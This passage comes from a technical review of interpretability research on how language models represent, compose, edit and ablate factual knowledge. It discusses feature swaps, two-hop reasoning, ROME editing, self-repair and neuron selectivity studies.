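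Swapping the verb worked much better. It succeeded 61% of the time when the question already asked for a past tense or a synonym, and 45% of the time when it already asked for an antonym. The model can therefore apply these relations to a verb that was not in the question. But introducing a relation through its component fails, which suggests that the component lacks something the model normally uses.

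In other failures, the model mixes the old request with the new one. One prompt asked for an antonym of "break", and Deng and colleagues steered the model towards capitalising "include" instead. The answer should have been "Include", but the model wrote "Exclude". It used the new verb and capitalised it, but it still gave an antonym even though the antonym component had been ablated. Swaps from the past tense to capitalisation similarly produced phrases like "The Past Tense Of The Word". Here the capitalisation component seems to impose a style of writing rather than an operation on one word.

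Word swaps can also be incomplete. After a swap from "fish" to "here" in translation, the model wrote the Spanish or German word for "sea", and after a swap from "fish" to "run", it wrote a Spanish word for "river". Deng and colleagues suggest that other features connected with water stayed active when they removed the fish component. The component for the verb "sink" may instead represent words beginning with s, since swaps towards the verb's past tense produced "sought" and "slid". These are single examples, but they show how a component can be incomplete or wrongly named and still have a recognisable effect.

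Deng and colleagues explain the failed relations by contrasting them with the ones that work. A currency component can work by making the names of currencies more likely, while the country component determines which one. Antonyms form no comparable group, since nearly any word is the antonym of some other word. Past-tense forms are a distinct group, but every verb has one, and a specialised component for so many words might be inefficient. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads are a better place to look for such relations, citing the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, which can convey both antonyms and past tenses.

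A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, offers some support. It examines the matrices that attention heads use to transform the information they copy, and reports that some heads, in models of various sizes, turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". If a head's weights map a word to its opposite, the relation is partly in the weights, and the activations only have to trigger that head. Amplifying features that usually accompany an antonym question might not trigger it.

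But the relation being located in attention heads can't be the whole explanation. Heads write their output into the residual stream, which the sparse autoencoders take as input, so the method should in principle be able to pick up a signal from the heads. The relation may therefore come from attention heads and still have features that the top-five rule or the density filter excluded.

The result may also be specific to Gemma. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used probes to select sparse features connected with relations between words, including hypernymy, the relation of "dog" to the broader term "animal", and then patched those features. Llama 3.1 was the only model tested in which the selected features had strong effects both when used to introduce a relation and when removed. In every model, random features had less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones.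 Methods that use sparse features can therefore sometimes work on broad relations, but their success depends a lot on the model.

### Swaps in Claude and other models

Anthropic researchers obtained a successful antonym swap in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" and changed three things separately:

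- the operation, from antonym to synonym
- the word, from "small" to "hot"
- the language of the answer

Each swap had the expected effect. Some features were specific to one language, often near the input and output, while more abstract features were shared between languages, often in the middle layers. The swap to synonyms needed about four times the usual activation, and this figure was similar across languages. If each language had its own representation of "synonym", we might expect the required strength to vary more.

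This is direct evidence that an antonym relation can be separated from the word the model applies it to, which Deng and colleagues could not show in Gemma. The results might differ because of model size, tools or the choice of features. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of MLPs in several layers at once, and studied a few prompts in detail. The result therefore shows that such a swap is possible, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the 0% in Gemma.

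Output language is the relation with the most support from different methods. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that a few frequently active language features in the final layers were enough to change a model's output language. In Gemma 2 2B, the output-language components are also in the later layers, and 98% of swaps succeed. Dumas and colleagues had already changed the language of a word without changing its meaning by moving whole vectors between prompts, so the result does not depend on sparse features.

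There is still little evidence from larger models. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the full grid of country and relation swaps beyond Gemma 2 9B. The other experiments, which use different tools and tasks, make it more likely that separable relations are common in language models, but they don't show whether a joint swap would succeed 90% of the time in a current frontier model.

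### What a successful swap shows about normal operation

Swapping a component can produce the predicted answer without showing how the model normally answers, because pushing a feature hard enough may activate later parts of the network that play no role in an ordinary question. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) proposes tests that distinguish control over a model's behaviour from two stronger claims. A feature is *sufficient* if giving it the value it has on one natural prompt reproduces the behaviour seen on that prompt. The model *uses* a feature if the model's own computation depends on it.

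The tests copy values between two matched prompts instead of choosing a steering strength. *Installation* takes a feature's value from the prompt that shows the behaviour and inserts it into the one that does not. Its result is a fraction:

installation strength = (behaviour after installation − original behaviour) / (natural difference between the prompts)

A value of 1 means the feature carries the entire difference. *Removal* copies the value in the other direction and measures what share of the difference disappears. In *downstream rescue*, researchers disturb an earlier part of the model, restore only the feature, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. A high score on either removal or rescue can be enough to show that the model uses the feature, but a low score on one does not rule this out, because backup components may hide the effect of a removal.

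Che and Li applied the tests to a published feature from the same collection of autoencoders that Deng and colleagues used. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, this feature fires on names the model doesn't know, and steering strongly with it makes the model decline to answer. But when Che and Li set the feature to values within its natural range, the model's behaviour barely changed, and installing it transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference between known and unknown names. So the feature tracks unknown names and can make the model decline, but it carries little of the signal that normally makes the model do so.

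Testing whether a component is sufficient and testing whether the model uses it can also give different results. Che and Li computed a direction that separates known from unknown names in two models, without an autoencoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, installing it had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one. The Llama result would make sense if the model had other ways to represent the same information.

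In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, a set of 147 sparse features for grammatical number scored highly on these tests for both sufficiency and use. The features, found at six places in the network, determine whether the model prefers "is" or "are" after a noun. This is encouraging for the country components, which are also groups of features from several layers, but the score depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model.

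For countries, the ablation results provide part of the missing evidence. A feature specific to China should normally be inactive when the question is about Nigeria, so setting it to zero gives it roughly the value it would have on a Nigerian prompt. The ablation is therefore similar to a removal test, and the loss of "Beijing" is good evidence that the model uses the China component, at least to identify the country. The test of installing the Nigeria component was less fair, because the researchers chose the component's strength to maximise the number of correct answers.

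The case is weaker for relations. Swaps towards currency succeeded 85% of the time, but "Yuan" remained the top answer when the researchers removed the currency component without adding another, so the component can control the answer without being essential to it. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that relations work at natural values, because they copied vectors between prompts in Mistral 7B without amplifying them. But they copied whole vectors, so their result doesn't show whether the features in Gemma's relation components carry the relation.

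The installation test would be easy to adapt to the country components. Researchers would ask Gemma for Nigeria's capital and record the natural values of all the China and Nigeria features at the country's token. They would then ask the same question about China with the features set to these values, without tuning anything. The intact model gives "Abuja" a probability of 85% for Nigeria and, presumably, close to 0% for China. If the installed values raised the probability for China to 80%, the components would carry nearly all of what distinguishes the two countries for this question. If they raised it only to 20%, the components would miss most of that difference, and the 96% success rate would depend heavily on the extra push.

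## Facts that need two steps

A model can complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call Texas, which the prompt doesn't name, the bridge entity. If a model has a reusable part for capitals, that part should work on Texas whether the prompt names the state or the model has to infer it. A model that had memorised the answer for Dallas would not need a part for Texas or a part for capitals.

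The model has to do this in one pass through its layers, without writing "Texas" down. The bridge entity exists only as a vector, and only layers above the one where it appears can use it.

### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers traced this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They grouped related transcoder features by hand and mapped which groups activate which others:

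- Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas in general.
- Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
- The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together raise the probability of "Austin".

The map also contains a shortcut, a direct link from Dallas to features that promote "Austin".

The map describes an approximation of the model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the model itself. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they pushed the Dallas features to a negative value, the Texas features also became less active, but the capital-promoting features stayed largely active. The model then answered with the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).

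Next they suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for another place, taken from a similar prompt about a different city:

| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
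| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

This is stronger evidence than swapping an entity named in the prompt. Ablating China features may only have the same effect as deleting the word "China" from the question, but Texas isn't in the question, so the model must have inferred it and then used it.

Using eightfold strengths is a weakness of the experiment, for the same reason as in Deng and colleagues' steering experiments. The researchers suggest that places other than US states may need a stronger intervention because they fit less naturally into this prompt. They also chose the example because it worked. Their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from this experiment how often Claude answers two-step questions this way.

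### When the first answer comes too late

Every layer can add facts about Texas if the prompt names it. But when the model has to infer Texas, the vector for Texas appears only partway through the layers, too late for the model to use any facts about it stored in lower layers. *DiscoLoop* (2026) calls this the "depth-local storage" problem.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They used questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped any question that the model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer".

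To find out when the bridge entity appears, they inserted vectors from each layer into another prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer first became readable at the last token at layer 13.5. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9. Results from the other models are weaker evidence that failures happen because the bridge entity appears too late. In three of them it also appeared later in the failed cases, once by only 0.2 layers, and in two it appeared earlier.

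Their main test, *back-patching*, gives the model a second chance to use its early layers. Biran and colleagues saved a vector from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same token in a lower layer. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The table shows the percentage of failed questions for which at least one choice of layers produced the right answer:

| Model | Patch at end of first hop | Patch at last token |
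|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 62 |

These figures are generous, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer and patching has to work for only one of them, so some successes may be luck. But the pattern of successes fits the explanation. In Llama 2 13B, for example, patching the end of the first hop into the highest layers never worked, as we would expect if the vector needs several more layers of processing.

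*Back Attention* (2025) partly agrees. In its analysis, layers 7 to 20 add an entity's features and layers 20 to 31 combine those features with a relation. In failed cases, the last token picks up information about the bridge entity at about layer 28, so only the last few layers can use it. The model then tends to output the bridge entity itself, such as "Texas".

### The same problem in newer models

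Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often models fail a two-step question when they can answer each step separately. Across four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version. It did not improve between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, so scale alone seems to help less as models grow.

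There is also direct evidence that timing still matters. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B by inserting a vector for the right bridge entity at the end of the words that describe it, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. The vector came from a neutral sentence that named the entity. Inserting it in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, while inserting it in later layers failed. Even naming the entity outright gave only 22–34%, so there was little room for further improvement.

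Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain the failure in a small model whose training data they fully controlled. They taught an eight-layer transformer invented facts, each on its own, and also gave it two-step questions built from some of those facts. The model did well on new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in a two-step question during training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen the second fact only on its own.

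In both cases the model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and the problem arose in the layers above. When the model answered a one-step question, its lower layers had already found the answer, and a linear map could predict the final vector from layer 5 almost perfectly. The upper layers had therefore learned only to convert an answer into an output, not to look up the fact.

If so, letting the model use its lower layers twice should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, and the model then generalised to all the types of two-step question. Models that reuse layers like this are called looped transformers, and they still need suitable training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) cites two looped transformers that succeeded, one trained on about 7 two-step facts for each one-step fact and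 the other on about 13. An ordinary eight-layer transformer with the same amount of computation failed in the first of these settings.

A second obstacle is that an inferred entity may not have the form that the lower layers normally receive. In looped models, *DiscoLoop* found that the bridge entity could be almost perfectly readable after the first loop even when its vector was poorly aligned with the entity's token embedding. Adding this embedding to the next loop's input gave near-perfect accuracy. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in ordinary transformers and proposes training on sequences in which an entity is followed by itself.

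However, the wrong depth of stored facts can't be the whole problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary facts in the prompt, so the models didn't need to recall any from their weights. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers beat the guessing rate of 33%. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. These studies don't cover the largest models of 2026, which may manage more steps in a single pass.

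### Routes that skip the bridge entity

A correct answer doesn't show that a model found the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a two-step task, each with only an input and a final answer, followed by a new input. They scored the vectors inside Llama 3 3B against its vocabulary at every layer, for questions where the model answered each step and the combination correctly.

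Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when a model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite became readable in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. For "bogus", the model would pass through "authentic" on the way to "auténtico". They call this the compositional route. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director, and they call this the direct route. In 82% of individual examples, the signal for an intermediate answer was either very weak or strong, so most examples clearly fit one route or the other.

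The best predictor of the route was how well adding a single fixed vector to the input could produce the answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a vector that, when added to the input's embedding, approximated the output vector for the answer's first token. Across 12 tasks, the quality of the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared, and a good fit was associated with the direct route. The model seems to treat a combination as one relation if training has already given the inputs and answers a simple geometric relationship, and otherwise to take the two steps separately.

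This is a correlation, and the type of answer could explain some of it. The first tokens of birth years are very similar, so one vector may fit them well without capturing anything about films. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route, so the direct route isn't just a sign of failure. The prompts also matter. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left both relations unnamed to avoid pushing models towards the compositional route, whereas Biran and colleagues spelled out both.

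Models can also learn direct routes from text that mentions the first entity and the answer together. Documents about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, which may explain the shortcut in Claude. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. In the second case, no training text could have linked the first entity to the answer, so the models must have gone through the bridge entity.

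### What each extra step costs

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how large a transformer must be to answer questions with k steps. There are N entities and R relations, every fact is random, and the model must never make a mistake. They give two designs that answer in a single pass and one that writes out each step. The table shows how their sizes grow, leaving out constants:

| Design | Layers | Embedding dimensions | MLP width |
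|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | k | k + log N + log R | N · R |
| Store every k-step answer in the entity's embedding | k | Rᵏ · log N + k | Rᵏ · log N |
| Write out each step | 1 | R · log N + k | R · log N |

In the first design, every layer has an MLP large enough to store all the facts, because any of them might be needed at any step. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, each layer stores 65,536 facts. In the second, Dallas's embedding contains its state, its state's capital, its state's governor and so on, and each layer discards the branches that are irrelevant to the question. With 16 relations, each entity has 256 two-step answers and 4,096 three-step answers. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that the embedding and the rest of the network can't both be small if the model answers in a single pass, although their bound is loose for embeddings of intermediate size.

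Writing out the steps removes this trade-off. Once the model has written "Texas", it can start again from Texas's embedding, which already contains the capital, and select that capital as it would for a one-step question. The same small network can repeat this for any number of steps.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, are consistent with this. The failure rate was 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. But o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in ways other than reasoning. Real facts contain regularities that random ones don't, so a language model may need less capacity than the theorems require.

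### Whether the model reuses its parts

Successful two-step answers are evidence that entity representations are reusable. The experiments on Qwen suggest that representations of inferred and named entities are interchangeable, because a vector from a sentence that names the entity could replace the vector for the inferred entity. The swap in the Dallas experiment doesn't show this, because the California features came from a prompt in which the model had also inferred the state. In Zhang and colleagues' small model, a bridge entity's vector from one fact came to work in questions that reached the same entity through another fact.

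The evidence that models can reuse the lookup itself is weaker. In these experiments, the part that answers "What is the capital of Texas?" often works only if the model has identified Texas before the layers that look up the capital. The parts therefore combine less reliably than the modularity hypothesis predicts.

Direct routes are a different kind of counterevidence. If a model goes straight from a film to its director's birth year, replacing the director's representation should leave the answer unchanged. The model has in effect added a column, "director's birth year", to the grid of facts instead of combining two existing ones. Films and this new relation could still be separate parts, so direct routes don't refute modularity for single facts. But a correct answer to a two-step question doesn't show that the model reused its one-step parts. The two routes can also coexist, as they do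 for Dallas, where the direct link was evidently too weak to preserve the answer "Austin" when researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California.

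## Whether the parts can be edited or removed separately

The parts of a fact are detachable if we can change or remove one without affecting the rest. This is the strictest sense of modularity, and parts that a model can exchange or reuse may not be detachable. Researchers test for detachability by editing the weights that seem to store a fact, or by switching off neurons and checking what else stops working.

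### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing together with an editing method called ROME, which rewrites one fact by changing one MLP layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the idea behind it. The MLP's second matrix, W, turns the neuron activations at the entity's last token (the key, k) into an output (the value, v):

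W · k = v

Suppose we want the model to name Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's team instead of FC Barcelona. The method first searches for an output v* that makes the new answer likely. It then adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key produces the new output:

(W + Δ) · k ≈ v*

An edit should leave the outputs for other keys nearly unchanged. Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit partly from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layer that tracing identifies for it.

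*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing results predict how well edits work, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

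Those percentages are low partly because edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation to explain. But in the paper's repeat tests with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The erasure result is the most relevant to whether parts can be removed separately, since knowing where a fact seemed to be was little help in removing it.

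The paper suggests that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute, which would mean that many layers are able to store a fact even if only some of them do. Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that the entity's representation has to go through, whether or not the fact is stored there. On either explanation, a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact was in the edited weights.

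Later work gives another reason to doubt that tracing can pick out a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 for two other phrasings. These are only a few examples, but if a fact were stored in one layer, rewording the prompt should not change the layer that tracing finds.

Tracing is better at finding the right token to edit than the right layer. Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Every token in these models can attend to the whole entity, yet both tracing and editing still pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the entity's last token. Edits worked across a broad range of layers but much less well at tokens after the entity. The best layers overlapped with, but did not exactly match, those found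 by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

Whole layers may be too coarse a unit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better edits than methods based on causal tracing, with fewer side effects on similar but unrelated facts. This is a practical reason to look for smaller parts, but it doesn't show that the selected neurons held the old fact, because editing them could also work by overriding something stored elsewhere.

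### Editing from the entity side and the relation side

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, used editing to ask whether entities and relations are stored separately. They reasoned that a fact is the same fact whichever part of it the model has to supply, so an edit made from one side should also show up on the other. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, an earlier version of the work, give the example of Lyon's twin city, which they change from Beirut to Manila:

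- The entity prompt is "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", and the edit makes "Manila" more likely.
- The relation prompts name both cities, as in "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". The edit makes "twin city" more likely here and less likely when the second city is Beirut.

After each kind of edit, they tested the model on both kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one. The brackets show the new answer's average lead in probability, in percentage points.

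| Edit | Entity prompts | Relation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT-J, from the entity side | 99.99% (99.49) | 91.37% (0.13) |
| ROME on GPT-J, from the relation side | 30.95% (−3.83) | 100% (98.51) |
| Knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL, from the entity side | 30.45% (−2.08) | 83.42% (0.08) |

The relation edits worked on relation prompts and usually failed on entity prompts. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's parameters represent entities and relations separately.

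The 91% score is weak evidence that entity edits carry over to relation prompts, because the new answer's average lead there was only 0.13 points. The edit to knowledge neurons scored 83% on relation prompts even though it mostly failed on its own entity prompts. An edit may therefore score this high with little or no real change to the model's factual knowledge, and neither version of the work reports the unedited model's score. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of edit had much effect on the other kind of prompt.

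Separate storage is one explanation for this, but the model must also output a city for one prompt and the name of a relation for the other. There is no obvious reason why an edit that makes the model write "twin city" after reading "Lyon" and "Manila" would also make it write "Manila" after reading "twin city" and "Lyon". The two statements are logically equivalent, but the model may compute them in different ways.

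An edit can fail even when the fact and the question stay the same, if the model answers from a different state. In Park and Jo's diffusion models, edits worked for one-token answers but failed increasingly often as answers got longer. Each edit had been fitted to a prompt in which the whole answer was blank. Once the model had filled in "Inter", for example, it had to predict "Miami" from a half-filled answer, which the edit had never covered. Including such half-filled states when fitting the edit restored much of the performance.

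A control experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for Wei and colleagues' result. Researchers would edit Lyon's twin city as before, then ask which city is twinned with Manila, so that the answer is still a city but a different one from the edit. If the edit failed here too, the failure on relation prompts would be weak evidence about how the model stores relations.

Wei and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on 1,207 facts with noise on the relation words instead of the entity. They link relations to the higher MLP layers and the middle-to-upper attention layers, and conclude that attention stores relational knowledge too. The exact depth is uncertain because the earlier version of the paper describes the GPT-2 XL results differently, with the strongest attention effect between layers 10 and 20 of 48 and recovery that did not seem to depend on the MLPs in the higher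 layers.

The role of attention is easier to believe, but any account of recall would predict it, because attention has to carry information from the relation words to the last token. Tracing shows that the information passes through these heads, but it can't show that their weights store what a twin city is.

Each of these edits also targets a single cell of the grid. Testing whether the relation can be edited separately would require changing something about "twin city" or "capital city" in general and checking whether the answers for every entity change too.

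### When other parts take over

The network may compensate when a part is removed, although removal seems a more direct test than editing. Hochman and colleagues recount that when other researchers ablated one component, redundant components became active and partly repaired the damage, a form of self-repair those researchers called the "hydra effect". Others found backup attention heads that do the same job as the main heads but become active only when the main heads are disrupted.

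Self-repair can hide how much the model normally relies on a part. In a made-up example, one head adds 4 to the score of "Beijing" and a backup head adds nothing. When we ablate the first head, the backup starts to add 3. The score falls by only 1, so we would greatly underestimate how much the first head contributes in a normal run.

Backup by other components can also make a shared part look like a dedicated one. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit for "Beijing" in questions about China and 4 to the logit for "Abuja" in questions about Nigeria, but other components compensate for its loss only in the Nigeria questions, where they restore 3 of the 4. Ablating the head then lowers "Beijing" by 4 and "Abuja" by 1. The head looks specific to China, although it contributes equally to both answers. An ablation that mainly affects one group of facts is therefore weaker evidence of a dedicated part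 than it seems.

One remedy is to hold the later components at their values from the intact run, so that they can't react to the ablation. In the example, both scores would then fall by 4. This measures what the head contributes directly, but it puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own. Another remedy is to ablate the suspected backup as well. This matters for Liu and colleagues' relation neurons, because many facts survived the loss of either of two groups but not of both. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found at the entity's own tokens pose a similar problem.

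Self-repair is also a possible reason why "Yuan" remained the top answer when Deng and colleagues removed Gemma's currency component.

### What knowledge neurons do not establish

These difficulties weaken the case for knowledge neurons, which rests mainly on Dai and colleagues' finding that changing the neurons changes the model's answers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out what tests of this kind leave open:

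- whether stronger localisation predicts a larger effect
- whether one has to change those particular neurons to get the effect
- whether the same change would work as well, or better, somewhere else in the network

Self-repair also makes the results of removing neurons harder to interpret. If the right answer becomes only somewhat less likely, those neurons may hold only part of the fact, or other neurons may have compensated for the loss.

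The results for editing are worse. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, editing knowledge neurons made the new answer more likely than the old one in only 30% of cases, while ROME succeeded in 99.9%. Dai and colleagues developed the knowledge-neuron method on BERT, which may account for some of the gap. But ROME changes a whole matrix in a layer chosen in advance, without looking for neurons specific to the fact. Its success supports the doubts that *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* raised about such neurons.

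### Neurons for languages but not for academic subjects

Individual facts may be too small to have neurons of their own, but larger bodies of knowledge might have them. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for dedicated neurons at two levels. The first was four academic subject areas (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a combined 939,008 MLP neurons.

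For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over text from each of the four domains at that level. The neuron's share for domain d is

share(d) = average activation on d / sum of its averages on all four domains

A neuron that responds equally to all four domains has a share of 25% for each. One with average responses of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a share of 60% for the first domain. Armstrong and colleagues used 60% as their threshold for strong selectivity.

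They then set to zero the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for one domain and measured the damage to all four. From this they subtracted the damage caused by removing the same number of random neurons. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the subjects, and prediction loss on ordinary text for the languages and code. The ranges in the table are across the three models:

| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
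|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Largest overlap between two domains' sets | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Average damage to the same domain | Accuracy falls by 0.12–0.18 | Loss rises by 1.82–3.37 |
| Average damage to the other domains | Accuracy falls by 0.03–0.08 | Loss changes by −0.06 to +0.01 |

(Accuracy appears to be on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of 1.82 in loss means that the probability of the right token falls to about a sixth of its previous value on average.)

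Languages and code can be removed from a model almost independently of one another. In the most extreme case, removing the Chinese neurons from Mistral 7B raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 and on English by 0.013.

The academic subjects could not be removed separately, although a linear probe could identify a question's subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues call the damage for subjects "flat", which is a little too strong, because removing a subject's neurons did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. The two levels were also measured differently, one by multiple-choice accuracy and the other by prediction loss, which could explain part of the contrast.

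The subjects' sets of neurons barely overlap, yet removing one set also harms the model's performance on the other subjects. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that the sets have separate functions.

Even the languages and code appear separate only from the other domains in the test. Tasks outside the test can still depend on their neurons. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random removal did. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13 points, and removing the Chinese ones lowered it by 10.

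Armstrong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training on one mostly changes different neurons from training on the other. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training is less likely to separate them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training data. For example, they attribute Llama's loss of mathematical ability after its Chinese neurons were removed to Chinese mathematical text in its training data, without knowing how much there was.

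### Neurons shared between similar kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about modularity. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fall into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

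They selected neurons by their effect on the answer instead of their average activity. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". A neuron's score at the last token is

score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer

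A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that activation. Scoring neurons this way approximates the results of patching each one separately, but is faster.

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

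Next they took the neurons selected for one task and disrupted them while the model did another. They gave each neuron the value it would have on the second task's alternative prompt, which keeps activations within their normal range. These were the average drops in accuracy:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
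| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall averages were 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between them. The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally would lower that average to about 19%.

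Tasks in the same domain may share neurons because of their format rather than the reasoning they require. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt layout, and most arithmetic tasks end in a number. Han and colleagues checked whether shared vocabulary could explain the result. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, only the division between language and everything else appeared. Controlling for prompt similarity also did not remove the effect. These checks make vocabulary an unlikely explanation, but GPT-2 is a less effective control for answer type, because a weak model might also lack neurons that prepare a particular type of answer.

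### Whether the two results conflict

Armstrong and colleagues find no detachable neurons for academic subjects, while Han and colleagues find fairly separate ones for social and physical reasoning. Most of the difference could come from what each method measures. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 10 in each of four domains, but in arithmetic it varies between 8 and 12 depending on the numbers in the problem. Each domain accounts for 25% of the neuron's total average activation, so Armstrong and colleagues would call it unselective. Han and colleagues would count it among the most important neurons for arithmetic if the answer depends on whether its activation is 8 or 12.

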